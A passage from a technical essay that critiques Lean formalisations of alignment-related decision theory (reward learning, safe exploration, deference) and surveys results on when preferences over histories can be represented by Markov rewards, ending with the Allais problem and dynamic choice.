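Once Lean has accepted a contradiction, one can prove anything in a file that imports the contradiction. The one-shot theorem is safe because its proof doesn't need this axiom, and nothing in the printed listings uses it. `#print axioms` would list the axiom by name for any theorem that used it, so this fault is much easier to catch than the one in the continuity axiom.

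Other Lean projects have knowingly taken the same risk. *Formal verification of the Intmax protocol in Lean* declares an axiom that treats anything computationally infeasible as false. Its documentation states that this technically makes the system inconsistent, and the project stops Lean from applying the axiom automatically. There may be no convenient alternative when modelling cryptography, but reward learning can easily avoid the risk by defining the preference relation from the utility function so that nobody can replace it.

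The claim then becomes a theorem with a proof of a few lines, because "greater than or equal to" is complete and transitive on the real numbers. Unfortunately, the proof never uses the data, so the theorem also holds for a model trained on no comparisons. Adding independence and the repaired continuity axiom to the conclusion wouldn't change that, because every expected-utility ranking satisfies those too.

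Reward learning is meant to recover the utilities of the person who made the comparisons, but the three conditions fall far short of ensuring this. Suppose the only data is that someone prefers the best outcome to the worst. Utilities of (10, 5, 0) for the best, middle and worst outcomes fit, and so do utilities of (10, 9, 0). But the two models rank the middle outcome differently against a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The gamble is worth 6 under both models, while the middle outcome is worth 5 under the first and 9 under the second. Even a model that assigns 0 to everything fits every dataset, because fitting only requires the preferred lottery to be at least as good as the other.

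The consistency condition is also weak. It allows a dataset in which someone prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. A model that ranks by expected utility can fit those comparisons only by ranking all three equally. According to the appendix, a fuller version might check for such cycles.

### Safe exploration

The third listing is about "safe exploration in RL [reinforcement learning] with bounded regret". It contains a set of states, a set of actions, a utility and a safety value for each action in each state, a safety threshold, and a policy that assigns a lottery over actions to each state.

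The substantive condition is that the policy may give positive probability only to actions whose safety value meets the threshold. If the delivery robot is in a crowded corridor, driving slowly might have a safety value of 0.9, waiting 1, and pushing past people 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot can mix driving slowly and waiting in any proportion but can never push past people.

However, the robot knows every safety value and every utility from the start, and the listing contains no rule by which it could learn, so it isn't exploring. The listing also has no transitions, so the definition cannot express that a safe action leads somewhere dangerous. Driving off with a nearly flat battery may be harmless in itself but leave the robot stranded on a road. If every action on the road falls below the threshold, no policy satisfies the definition, even if the robot could easily have avoided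 the road. One could choose safety values that take the future into account, but calculating them would require the missing transitions.

The listing also has a lemma that, according to its comment, shows that safe policies preserve the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But the structure already includes the conclusion as a field, and the proof just returns that field. The field is redundant, since it only requires the ranking of action lotteries by expected utility to be complete and transitive, which it always is. It also doesn't mention the policy, so a robot that always waits satisfies it as well as one that delivers parcels.

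Li refers to a theorem called `verified_regret_bound` and says the resulting policies achieve Pareto-optimal performance, but the listing contains neither the theorem nor a definition of regret. A regret bound needs at least a sequence of choices, the rewards that followed and a comparison class. The safety condition is closer to a runtime monitor that blocks a trained policy's unsafe actions, although safety proofs for monitors usually need a model of what happens after each action.

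### Recovering utilities from answers

The last listing is meant to run, and Li describes it as verified code that turns raw preference data into a utility function. The example uses four stocks (Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon). An oracle function takes two lotteries over the stocks and returns whether the first is at least as good as the second. The printed oracle is a placeholder that always returns "true", so it ranks all lotteries as equally good. The code declares as an axiom that this oracle satisfies the preference axioms. This one is correct, and Li could have replaced it with a short proof.

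The program, `elicitUtility`, converts the oracle into a preference relation, carries over the proof of each preference axiom, and passes the result to a function that should construct the utilities. That function is also a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome.

0 is the right answer for every oracle that satisfies the printed axioms. The oracle's continuity condition has the same fault as the original, so only the oracle that always answers "true" meets it. That oracle is indifferent, and a constant utility function represents it. If the continuity condition were repaired, 0 would be wrong for all other oracles.

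Li has commented out the commands that would run the program, but leaves sample outputs beside them: 0.85 for Apple, 0.72 for Microsoft and 0.65 for Google. The appendix cites these lines as an indication that the program "successfully produces concrete numerical utilities", but the printed program can only produce zeros. The numbers could not come from the construction in Li's existence proof either. That construction gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, unless all are equally good. Apple, Microsoft and Google all have utilities strictly between 0 and 1, so Amazon, the only other stock, would have to be both the best and the worst.

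Besides a better placeholder, a working version should use fractions as the lotteries' probabilities, since no program can decide in general whether two real numbers are equal. The preference axioms also cover infinitely many lotteries, so no finite set of answers can establish that a real person satisfies them. The guarantee would have to assume that the person does.

### Placeholders and interfaces

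The code comments disclose much of this, labeling the oracle and the utility construction as placeholders and the coverage check as simplified. The appendix describes what fuller versions would do. There is a good case for working this way, because a definition of the right shape lets people start on whatever depends on it before anyone has finished the hard part.

Li and colleagues make the best version of this case in their 2026 project, where theorems take missing steps as named assumptions, or "bridges". When someone proves a bridge in another file, they can pass the proof to the theorem that needs it without changing the theorem. If a bridge turns out to be false, it affects only the theorems that assume it, whereas a false declared axiom affects everything that has access to it.

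They also test some of their assumptions before relying on them. The largest missing piece of their project is the construction of an additive utility function, and they prove that each remaining assumption holds whenever such a function exists. This gives them some confidence that they aren't spending months trying to prove something false. They report that these checks exposed an unsound candidate axiom and a condition that was too strong. The condition required the difference in utility between two fixed reference points to equal any given number. A simple example with two coordinates refuted this condition, and letting the reference points vary fixed it.

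The AI listings would have benefited from the same treatment. An attempt to construct an aligned AI with the same non-constant utility function as a human would have failed, first because of continuity and then because of the deference principle. A test of the reward-learning axiom on a model with its own preference relation would also have failed.

The defence fits the utility construction better than any other placeholder. The construction takes a preference relation and returns a number for each outcome, and someone could fill it in using the existence proof. It would be better if it also had to return a proof that the numbers represent the preferences. With the repaired continuity axiom, Lean would then reject a function that always returns 0.

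The text also describes things that the listings don't contain. Besides the regret bound, it mentions a theorem called `alignment_with_learned_reward`, which supposedly connects reward learning to the definition of alignment, and a tool called `extract_utility_function`. Garg's *EconCSLib* (2026), a project for formalising economics papers in Lean, addresses this kind of mismatch with a review dashboard and auditing procedures for checking a paper's statements against their Lean versions.

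### What a sequential version has to add

The definition has no place for time or learning, so filling in placeholders wouldn't be enough for safe exploration. It needs an environment that gives the probabilities of the next observation from the history and the action. The policy has to take the history as its input, as any learner's does, and a learning rule has to update the agent's estimates after each step. Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean* includes such a rule for linear temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a state's estimated value using the reward and the state that follows.

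Safety then becomes a property of whole histories. A natural definition is that, in every environment the agent might face,

$$\Pr(\text{the agent ever reaches a catastrophic state}) \le \delta.$$

Limiting the risk of each action does not guarantee this. With a 0.1% risk at every step, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 steps is about 63%.

The set of possible environments matters as much as $\delta$. Suppose the agent has three actions, and for each one there is a possible environment in which it causes a catastrophe immediately. Any policy gives at least one action a probability of at least $1/3$ at the first step. In the environment where that action causes a catastrophe, the risk is therefore at least $1/3$, however well the agent would have learned later. So a useful theorem has to assume that the agent knows something at the start, such as one action that is safe in every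 environment.

A theorem about reward learning needs assumptions about where the comparisons come from, including how often people make mistakes. It should show that the learned rewards are probably close to the true ones, once both are on the same scale. The remaining errors can add up over time. If each reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$, a policy's discounted total is off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An error of 0.1 per step can grow to 1 when the discount factor is 0.9, and to 10 when it is 0.99.

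This is a practical problem too. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) discuss methods that learn separate models of reward and safety costs from human feedback, then search for a safe policy. They write that this works for language models, which they treat as making one choice per context, but that errors in both models accumulate in long control tasks.

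Deference also changes when an agent acts over time, because people may want to correct it or shut it down partway through. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* describes guarantees of deference for both single-step and multi-step settings, including those where the agent sees only part of its environment. The guarantees bound the probability of failure, allowing for errors in learning and planning. Li's deference principle compares lotteries over final outcomes, so it can cover a shutdown request only if each outcome records when the request came and what the agent did next. The outcomes would then be histories, and a reward-based learner would need a way to convert a utility for each history into a reward for each step.

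## From preferences over histories to rewards

The one-shot theorem assigns a utility to each whole history, and these utilities can be unrelated, even for two histories that differ only in their last step. A reward function takes far fewer numbers to specify. A robot with ten possible observations and four actions has more than 100 million possible five-step histories, while a reward function needs only 40 numbers, one for each pair of observation and action.

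One can always write a utility as a sum of rewards if the rewards may depend on the past. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define the reward for a step as the change in utility when that step is added to the history. The robot that should leave exactly one parcel at each of two houses has a utility of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Its reward for a delivery to the second house is 1 if only the first house has its parcel, −1 if both houses already have theirs, and 0 if neither does. These rewards add up to the right utility, but computing such rewards generally requires remembering the whole history. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and the one-shot preference axioms don't guarantee that one exists.

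### Adding up over dates

Economists met a version of this problem in the study of consumption over time. A stream $(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists what someone gets at each date, and a utility is additive if it has the form

$$U(x_1,\dots,x_n) = u_1(x_1) + \dots + u_n(x_n).$$

Any such preference is separable: if two streams agree at some dates, changing what they share at those dates never changes which stream is better. Debreu proved a converse in 1960, which Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, generalises. For complete, transitive and continuous preferences, separability is enough to give an additive utility if at least three dates matter. The online notes *2023 10 27 notes on separability* (2023) set out the different condition that two dates require, called double cancellation:

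$$\text{if } (a,p) \succsim (b,q) \text{ and } (b,r) \succsim (c,p), \text{ then } (a,r) \succsim (c,q).$$

An additive utility always satisfies this. Write the two premises as inequalities and add them, and the terms for $b$ and $p$ cancel.

Separability doesn't imply double cancellation. Suppose the robot's owner likes steady service, and scores Monday and Tuesday by the total number of parcels plus the smaller of the two daily numbers. More parcels on either day are better, so the preference is separable. Write (1, 4) for one parcel on Monday and four on Tuesday. Then (1, 1) and (0, 3) both score 3, and (0, 4) and (2, 1) both score 4. Double cancellation therefore requires (1, 4) to be at least as good as (2, 3), but (1, 4) scores 6 and (2, 3) scores 7. The preference violates double cancellation, so no additive utility can represent it.

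Debreu's topological approach relies on continuity. The algebraic approach, which Wakker prefers, assumes instead that one can offset a change at one date with a change at another. According to *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, such offsets need to be available at only two dates if double cancellation holds, or at three if separability holds.

Additive utility still allows an unrelated function at each date. In 1960 Koopmans linked the dates with a condition called stationarity, under which putting the same item in front of two streams doesn't change their order. After a shared first item, $u_2(a) + u_3(b) + \cdots$ must therefore rank the rest of the stream just as $u_1(a) + u_2(b) + \cdots$ does. Two additive utilities for the same preference can differ only by a common positive factor, here γ, and a constant at each date. Apart from constants, then,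 each date's utility is γ times the previous one's, with $u_2 = \gamma u_1$, $u_3 = \gamma u_2$, and so on. If a parcel is worth 1 today and 0.9 tomorrow, it must be worth 0.81 the day after.

This looks like the discounted total of a Markov decision process, but it requires that anything at one date can be combined with anything at the next. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that an agent's histories don't allow this, because each step has to start in the state where the last one ended.

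These results also concern only streams without uncertainty, so they don't determine the agent's attitude to risk. An agent could rank histories without uncertainty by the number of parcels delivered and still prefer one parcel for certain to a coin toss between three and none. Its utility for $n$ parcels might be $\sqrt{n}$, which gives the certain parcel a utility of 1 and the toss an expected utility of about 0.87. The one-shot theorem fixes the utility up to scale and an added constant, so $\sqrt{n}$, which isn't additive, can't be replaced by the number of parcels, which is.

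### Additive utility in Lean

Jingyuan Li's 2026 Lean project, which accompanies a paper by Li, Tsetlin and Wang, works towards a version of Debreu's theorem from a 1989 book by Wakker. That version replaces separability with tradeoff consistency, which requires comparisons between improvements to come out the same whichever coordinate one measures them against. (The project's name also includes Koopmans, but for a later result about concave utilities, not for discounting.)

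The main theorem assumes the hardest part, the construction of the additive utility, under the name `hConstruct`. Lean has checked much of the surrounding argument, often by assuming intermediate results, which are also named. For example, one theorem shows that additive utilities for pairs of coordinates combine into one for all coordinates. Another covers the uniqueness that the argument for discounting relies on.

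In a companion set of files, Li reduces the construction to one missing condition, double cancellation across pairs of coordinates. Li proves that two other conditions are equivalent to it in this setting, and that any of the three yields an additive utility when combined with the remaining axioms and some continuity and density assumptions. Li also proves a weaker theorem without this gap by assuming a numerical scale for the coordinates instead of constructing one. The files contain no `sorry`. The project as a whole still has two declared axioms about topology, but none of the audited theorems use them.

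The main result is a proof that double cancellation doesn't follow from the other axioms, which include tradeoff consistency. Li supports it with a counter-model, `additiveRealBoolPref`, which is supposed to satisfy those axioms and violate double cancellation. But this model is an additive preference over pairs of real numbers, and the project contains a proof that every additive preference satisfies double cancellation.

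In the model, the marks made with a single ruler don't form a dense grid. Take the preference that ranks pairs by their sum, and use the step from 0 to 1 in the second coordinate as a ruler for the first. Since (1, 0) is as good as (0, 1), the first mark after 0 is at 1. Since (2, 0) is as good as (1, 1), the next is at 2. The marks stay evenly spaced, so none falls between 1 and 2, however long the sequence gets. A proof that needs arbitrarily fine marks therefore can't get them from one ruler, though it can use a series of shorter ones. This is useful for writing the proof, but it is not evidence that double cancellation is independent of the axioms.

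Li does have a counterexample to a weaker claim, a preference over three coordinates that is separable in each single coordinate but violates double cancellation, like that of the owner who wants steady service. Tradeoff consistency is stronger than single-coordinate separability, and Wakker's theorem uses it to derive an additive utility, which implies double cancellation. Li lists Wakker's construction, a job of several months, as one way to remove the assumption, but that couldn't work if the headline claim were true. Double cancellation probably does follow, by a long proof that nobody has yet written in Lean.

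### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical reward. Since 2019, several papers have examined which preferences make this true.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) begins with preferences that don't fit a fixed discount factor. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. It can jump down a level but can't climb back up, and Pitis also gives utilities to four routes that include jumps. With one state per path and a discount factor of 0.9, rewards that fit the high path and those four routes imply utilities of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the low path. Every other fixed discount factor below 1 also reverses their order.

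Pitis then applies the one-shot theorem to pairs of a starting state and a policy. The continuity axiom here has the strict premises that the one in Li's 2025 proof lacks. Further axioms include dynamic consistency and a mild form of impatience. The resulting utility has a reward and a discount factor for each state and action, and the factor can exceed 1 at some steps as long as the agent discounts in the long run. There is also an MDP with a fixed discount factor whose optimal value function matches the true utility of the best policy. However, this MDP can give other policies the wrong value, which matters for any agent that has to choose between suboptimal policies.

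Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need only one extra axiom, memorylessness: if two lotteries over futures begin in the same state, adding the same past to both doesn't change which is better. So for a transition $t$, the utility of "$t$, then $L$" and the utility of $L$ rank all lotteries $L$ the same way. By the uniqueness part of the one-shot theorem, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

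$$u(t \cdot L) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(L), \qquad m(t) > 0.$$

Each transition has a reward $r(t)$ and a multiplier $m(t)$ for everything that comes later. If the robot damages a wheel, for instance, the reward might be −1 and the multiplier 0.5, because later deliveries would be worth half as much.

A plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. Under this axiom, the ranking must stay the same even when the shared past is changed in only one branch of a lottery. A plain sum can also reproduce discounting. If the process has a 10% chance of ending after each step, the expected total is the same as with a discount factor of 0.9.

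### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues use a single axiom that covers plain sums, fixed discounting and discount factors that vary from step to step, provided that none exceeds 1. Their histories are finite sequences of transitions, where a transition $t$ is an observation and the action that follows it. $A$ and $B$ are lotteries over histories, and $t \cdot A$ means $t$ followed by a history drawn from $A$. The axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that for every $t$, $A$ and $B$,

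$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may differ between transitions. If γ(t) = 1, both sides are fair coin tosses between $A$ and $B$, and the agent doesn't care which of them comes after $t$ and which comes without it. In general, the axiom makes the preference for $t \cdot A$ over $t \cdot B$ exactly γ(t) times as strong as the preference for $A$ over $B$. It measures this strength with lotteries, so it never has to mention a utility.

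Choose $u$ so that the empty history ε has a utility of 0, let $r(t) = u(t)$, and set $B = ε$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,u(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,u(\varepsilon) &= \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,u(t) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,u(A)\\
u(t\cdot A) + \gamma(t)\,u(\varepsilon) &= u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)\\
u(t\cdot A) &= r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A).
\end{aligned}$$

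The first line is expected utility applied to both sides of the axiom, and the second multiplies through by $1+\gamma(t)$. Applying the last line repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3).$$

For example, let $r(t) = 1$ and $\gamma(t) = 0.5$, and let $A$ and $B$ have utilities of 6 and 2. Then $t \cdot A$ is worth 4 and $t \cdot B$ is worth 2. The left side of the axiom is ⅔ · 4 + ⅓ · 2, the right side is ⅔ · 2 + ⅓ · 6, and both equal 10/3.

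The converse also holds, so the one-shot axioms and temporal γ-indifference together characterise the preferences that a Markov reward can represent. If γ(t) is the same number below 1 for every transition, the result is the usual discounted sum. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the axiom with such a constant γ. A γ(t) of 0 means that nothing after $t$ matters, as at the end of an episode.

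The theorem ranks finite histories, but policies can run forever. Bowling and colleagues therefore count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected total reward so far is always at least as high. This is close to the usual value function but not identical. With a discount factor of 0.9, compare a policy that earns 10 at once and nothing later with one that earns 1 at every step. Under this definition the first is strictly better, because the second policy's total approaches 10 but never reaches it. The value function gives both policies exactly 10. If the discount factor is 1, the lead can also alternate between two policies forever, in which case neither is at least as good as the other. Applying a theorem about optimal policies in an MDP here would require a further lemma.

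### A Lean version, and what it needs

A revised version of the paper by Bowling and colleagues links to a Lean 4 formalisation of this theorem. The formalisation seems to be the only machine-checked derivation so far of a Markov reward from preference axioms.

The derivation above is easier to check than the expected-utility theorem it starts from. The two published versions of that theorem, in Isabelle and Lean, don't fit as they stand because both require finitely many outcomes, whereas there are infinitely many finite histories, often with no best or worst among them. But each lottery here gives positive probability to only finitely many histories, which suggests a way to extend the finite theorem. Unless the agent is indifferent to everything, we can pick one history that it strictly prefers to another. For every finite set of histories that contains both, the finite theorem gives a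 utility, which we can rescale so that the better of the two has utility 1 and the worse has utility 0. Any two of these utilities agree wherever their sets overlap, so together they define one utility for all histories.

That last step needs uniqueness. Parsert and Kaliszyk's theorem already covers finite sets inside an infinite type, but it doesn't include uniqueness. Li proves uniqueness, but from axioms that need repair. Anyone who wants to build on the new Lean theorem therefore needs to know whether it proves the expected-utility theorem for histories or assumes it.

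The supporting results in the paper contain slips of a kind that a proof assistant would catch:

- One theorem equates temporal γ-indifference with memorylessness when γ(t) can be any non-negative number. The proof assumes γ(t) > 0, and the claim is false at 0, where $t \cdot A$ and $t \cdot B$ are equally good even if $A$ is better than $B$. Shakerinava and colleagues avoid this with a version of memorylessness that has an exception for events after which nothing matters.
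- A lemma used in that proof picks the lotteries with the highest and lowest utility, which may not exist when histories can be arbitrarily long. Any two lotteries with different utilities would do.
- An algorithm for recovering rewards from preferences computes γ(t) as $u(t \cdot t)/u(t) - 1$. This divides by zero whenever $t$ has a reward of 0, as an hour of charging does for the robot. Lean defines division by zero to be 0, so a direct translation would give a discount factor of −1.

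None of these affects the main theorem.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start instead with a task someone wants done. In one version, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses it if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. They consider only deterministic policies that choose an action based on the current state.

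Their clearest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. For instance, a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and sets a lamp to red or green each time it enters one. Its owner wants the rooms to have different colours but doesn't care which is which. Let $a_R$ and $a_G$ be the discounted totals that the robot earns in the first room by always choosing red or green there, and let $b_R$ and $b_G$ be the corresponding totals for the second room.

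| First room, second room | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green | Yes | $a_R + b_G$ |
| Green, red | Yes | $a_G + b_R$ |
| Red, red | No | $a_R + b_R$ |
| Green, green | No | $a_G + b_G$ |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher values than both unacceptable ones. Changing the discount factor doesn't help. For similar reasons, no Markov reward can express the task of having a robot on a grid pick any direction it likes and stick to it.

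The lamp task violates temporal γ-indifference. The owner prefers green in the second room if the first was red, and red if the first was green. Under the axiom, a shared first step can weaken or remove a preference between two continuations, but can't reverse it.

These tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A linear program can find a suitable reward, or establish that there isn't one, in polynomial time. In some environments every set has a suitable reward. With one state and one action, for example, there is only one policy, and any reward expresses it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, nevertheless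 restate the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task.

How much this counts against the reward hypothesis depends on what one means by a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that rewards always suffice if the goal is a single policy, because one can give +1 for each action that agrees with the policy and −1 for each one that doesn't. For the lamps, this means choosing red and green in advance, which the owner would be happy with. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour at all, since an agent that receives its policy as its goal has nothing left to work out. They also reject another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, because the policies produce identical histories and a preference over histories can't favour either one. Both replies seem right to me, but they don't resolve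 the lamp task, because its owner cares about the histories themselves.

### Risk, constraints and absolute priorities

Other goals violate one of the one-shot axioms, so neither an expected utility nor a reward can represent them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions goals that involve incomparable values, which violate completeness.

Constraints on averages violate independence. Suppose a robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while bumping into people at most once a day on average. Delivering one parcel with no bumps is acceptable, and delivering three with two bumps is not. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot carries out the chosen option or does nothing all day. The second option now averages one bump, which is allowed, and 1.5 parcels, compared with 0.5 for the first, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use an example like this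 to argue that such constraints are at fault, because they make the right action after some history depend on what might have happened instead. If the robot knows that today is not an idle day, two bumps are again too many.

Penalising variance causes a similar problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its score is the average total minus three times the variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, which guarantees a total of 1 and a score of 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. They attribute the problem to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and propose adding the first reward to the state. A reward function can then produce the right optimal policy, but it can't reproduce the whole ranking, because the score also violates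 independence. A certain total of 2 scores higher than a certain total of 1, but when each is mixed equally with a certain 0, the mixture with 2 scores −2 and the mixture with 1 scores −0.25.

An absolute ban on catastrophes violates continuity, as in the discussion of Li's safety constraint. Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity and get rewards that are lists of numbers, which the agent compares by the first entry where they differ. If the first entry is minus the probability of a catastrophe and the second is the expected number of deliveries, (−0.09, 1) beats (−0.10, 50). Under memorylessness, the utility of a history is still the first reward plus a multiplier times the utility of the rest, but the multiplier is now a matrix.

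Their theorem, as stated, lacks an assumption needed to guarantee that the list is finite. Suppose there is only one kind of event, so that histories differ only in length. An agent compares two lotteries by finding the longest history whose probability differs between them, and prefers the lottery that makes that history more likely. This preference is complete, transitive, independent and memoryless. But each length is infinitely more important than the one before, so no finite list is long enough.

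### When the agent finds out

One objection concerns an agent that follows all the usual rules about changing its mind. Suppose a fair coin toss determines the prize the agent will collect in the evening, and the agent could learn the result either that morning or only in the evening. The lottery over prizes is the same either way, but Kreps and Porteus (1978) introduced temporal lotteries, which distinguish the two cases, and preferences that can favour one of them.

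In a simple case, the agent's value in the morning is $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the prize given what it knows by then, and its value the night before is the average of its possible morning values. If the news comes early, $p$ will be 1 or 0 in the morning, each equally likely, so the average is 0.5. If the news comes late, $p$ will still be 0.5, which gives 0.25, so the agent prefers to hear early. If the morning value were $\sqrt{p}$, it would prefer to wait. With either value function, a higher $p$ is always better, so the agent sticks to its plans.

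Histories include observations, so they already record when the news came. A utility function over histories can therefore represent an agent that simply enjoys hearing good news early, but it can't represent this agent. With late news there are two possible histories, winning and losing, and the cases $p = 1$ and $p = 0$ force their utilities to be 1 and 0. When $p = 0.5$, the expected utility is then 0.5, but the agent's value is 0.25.

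Adding $p$ to the state and giving a reward of $p^2$ in the morning works if the agent only waits. If the agent can still act in the afternoon to improve its chances, $p$ depends on its plan, and once it has collected the morning reward it has no incentive to carry the plan out. Pitis compares pairs of state and policy, which leave the uncertainty unresolved much as temporal lotteries do. But in that theory the value of a step is still a reward plus a multiple of the average value of the next state, so it cannot express the square.

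*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) changes the formula instead. One function condenses the uncertain future into a single number, and another combines that number with what the agent consumes now. In an ordinary MDP, the first is an average and the second is a discounted sum, but here both can be more general and can depend on the past. The theory covers problems with a last step and assumes dynamic consistency.

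### Enlarging the state

Adding memory to the state solves the lamp problem, as it did the parcel problem. If the state records the colour in the first room, a Markov reward can depend on whether the second room matches. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that extends this approach to goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

Pitis's general method treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same physical state and lead to the same ranking of all future policies. This can produce uncountably many states even if the original environment has finitely many. Haskell looks for the smallest memory that supports step-by-step evaluation. In this construction, two histories share a state if they end in the same physical state, are equally good with every future plan, and stay equivalent after any shared next step. For the robot, this would merge histories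 in which the same houses got their parcels in a different order, as long as the order doesn't affect its preferences. Haskell proves that no smaller memory supports the same evaluation, and that under some regularity conditions, solving the problem on the enlarged state gives an optimal policy for the original problem.

The designer who sets the agent's goal can sometimes see things that the agent can't. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by applying the axioms to the designer's observations. The reward is then Markov for the designer, but the agent may seem to get different rewards for the same action in the same situation.

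At the extreme, the state is the entire history. Every utility over histories then gives a Markov reward, but the agent never visits the same state twice, so it can't learn an action's value by trying it repeatedly in one state.

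## Decision trees and backward induction

Pitis and Haskell both assume dynamic consistency, meaning that their agents still want to carry out their plans when they reach a later choice. An expected-utility maximiser doesn't need this assumption, because the expected utility of its plan is a weighted average over the branches at each chance node. The best plan for the whole tree is therefore also best in every branch with positive probability. As Tarsney notes, such an agent ranks subtrees the same way regardless of the rest of the tree or its own past choices. Many people's preferences don't fit this pattern. The standard example is one the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

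### The Allais tree

In two decision problems, A and B, the agent has an 11% chance of getting to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. In the other 89% of cases, it has no choice to make and gets $1 million in problem A and nothing in problem B.

| Plan | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure million | $1 million for certain | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |
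| Gamble | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people who see these four lotteries without the tree prefer the certain million in problem A and the chance of $5 million in problem B. No expected-utility maximiser has both preferences, because the upper plan's expected utility minus the lower plan's is 0.11 u(1) − 0.10 u(5) − 0.01 u(0) in both problems.

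In the decision tree, an agent that gets to choose faces the same two options in both problems, and the 89% branch is no longer possible. If it looks only at what is still possible, it makes the same choice each time. It then breaks its plan for problem A if it gambles, or its plan for problem B if it takes the million.

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected-utility theory, had the usual preferences himself. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, recounts how Savage decided that they were a mistake. Savage compared them to ordering a new car with a $93.85 radio because the extra seems small next to the price of the car. A buyer who already had the car might never pay that much for a radio.

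Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, $1 million and $5 million. To value a gamble, it starts with the lowest possible utility and adds each increase to the next level, multiplied by the square of the probability of reaching at least that level. This is a case of rank-dependent utility, and would be expected utility if the probabilities weren't squared. In problem A, the sure million has value 1 and the gambling plan has value 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. In problem B, the corresponding values are 0.11² = 0.0121 and 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02. The agent therefore plans to take the million in A and gamble in B, which are the usual Allais preferences. But when it reaches the choice itself, the million has value 1 and the gamble has value 2 · (10/11)², or about 1.65. The agent then prefers to gamble in both problems, contrary to its plan for problem A.

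### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan among those it will actually follow. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and then sticks to it. In problem A they behave as follows:

| Chooser | Plan at the start | Later choice | Value, judged from the start |
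|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Take the million | Gamble | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Gamble | Gamble | 0.9901 |
| Resolute | Take the million | Take the million | 1 |

Suppose that, before the tree starts, someone offers the agent a sure payment with a value of 0.995 in place of the tree. The sophisticated chooser accepts, although the tree contains a path to a certain million, because it knows it wouldn't follow that path. The naive and resolute choosers both refuse, and the naive chooser ends up with 0.9901 while the resolute chooser gets 1.

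So the resolute chooser does best by the standards all three share at the start. Sticking to a plan can be hard for people, but a program can store and execute its plan without willpower. People often argue that training will turn artificial agents into expected-utility maximisers because other agents are open to sure losses. Tarsney is sceptical of that argument, and the resolute chooser gives some support to this scepticism because it avoids the loss here without maximising expected utility.

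### Hammond's argument for independence

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) turned this kind of conflict into a general argument for the independence axiom. A simplified version uses three assumptions:

- Dynamic consistency: the agent's later choices match its plan.
- Ignoring past risks: a choice depends only on what is still possible.
- Reduction of compound lotteries: the agent evaluates a plan only by the final probabilities of the outcomes.

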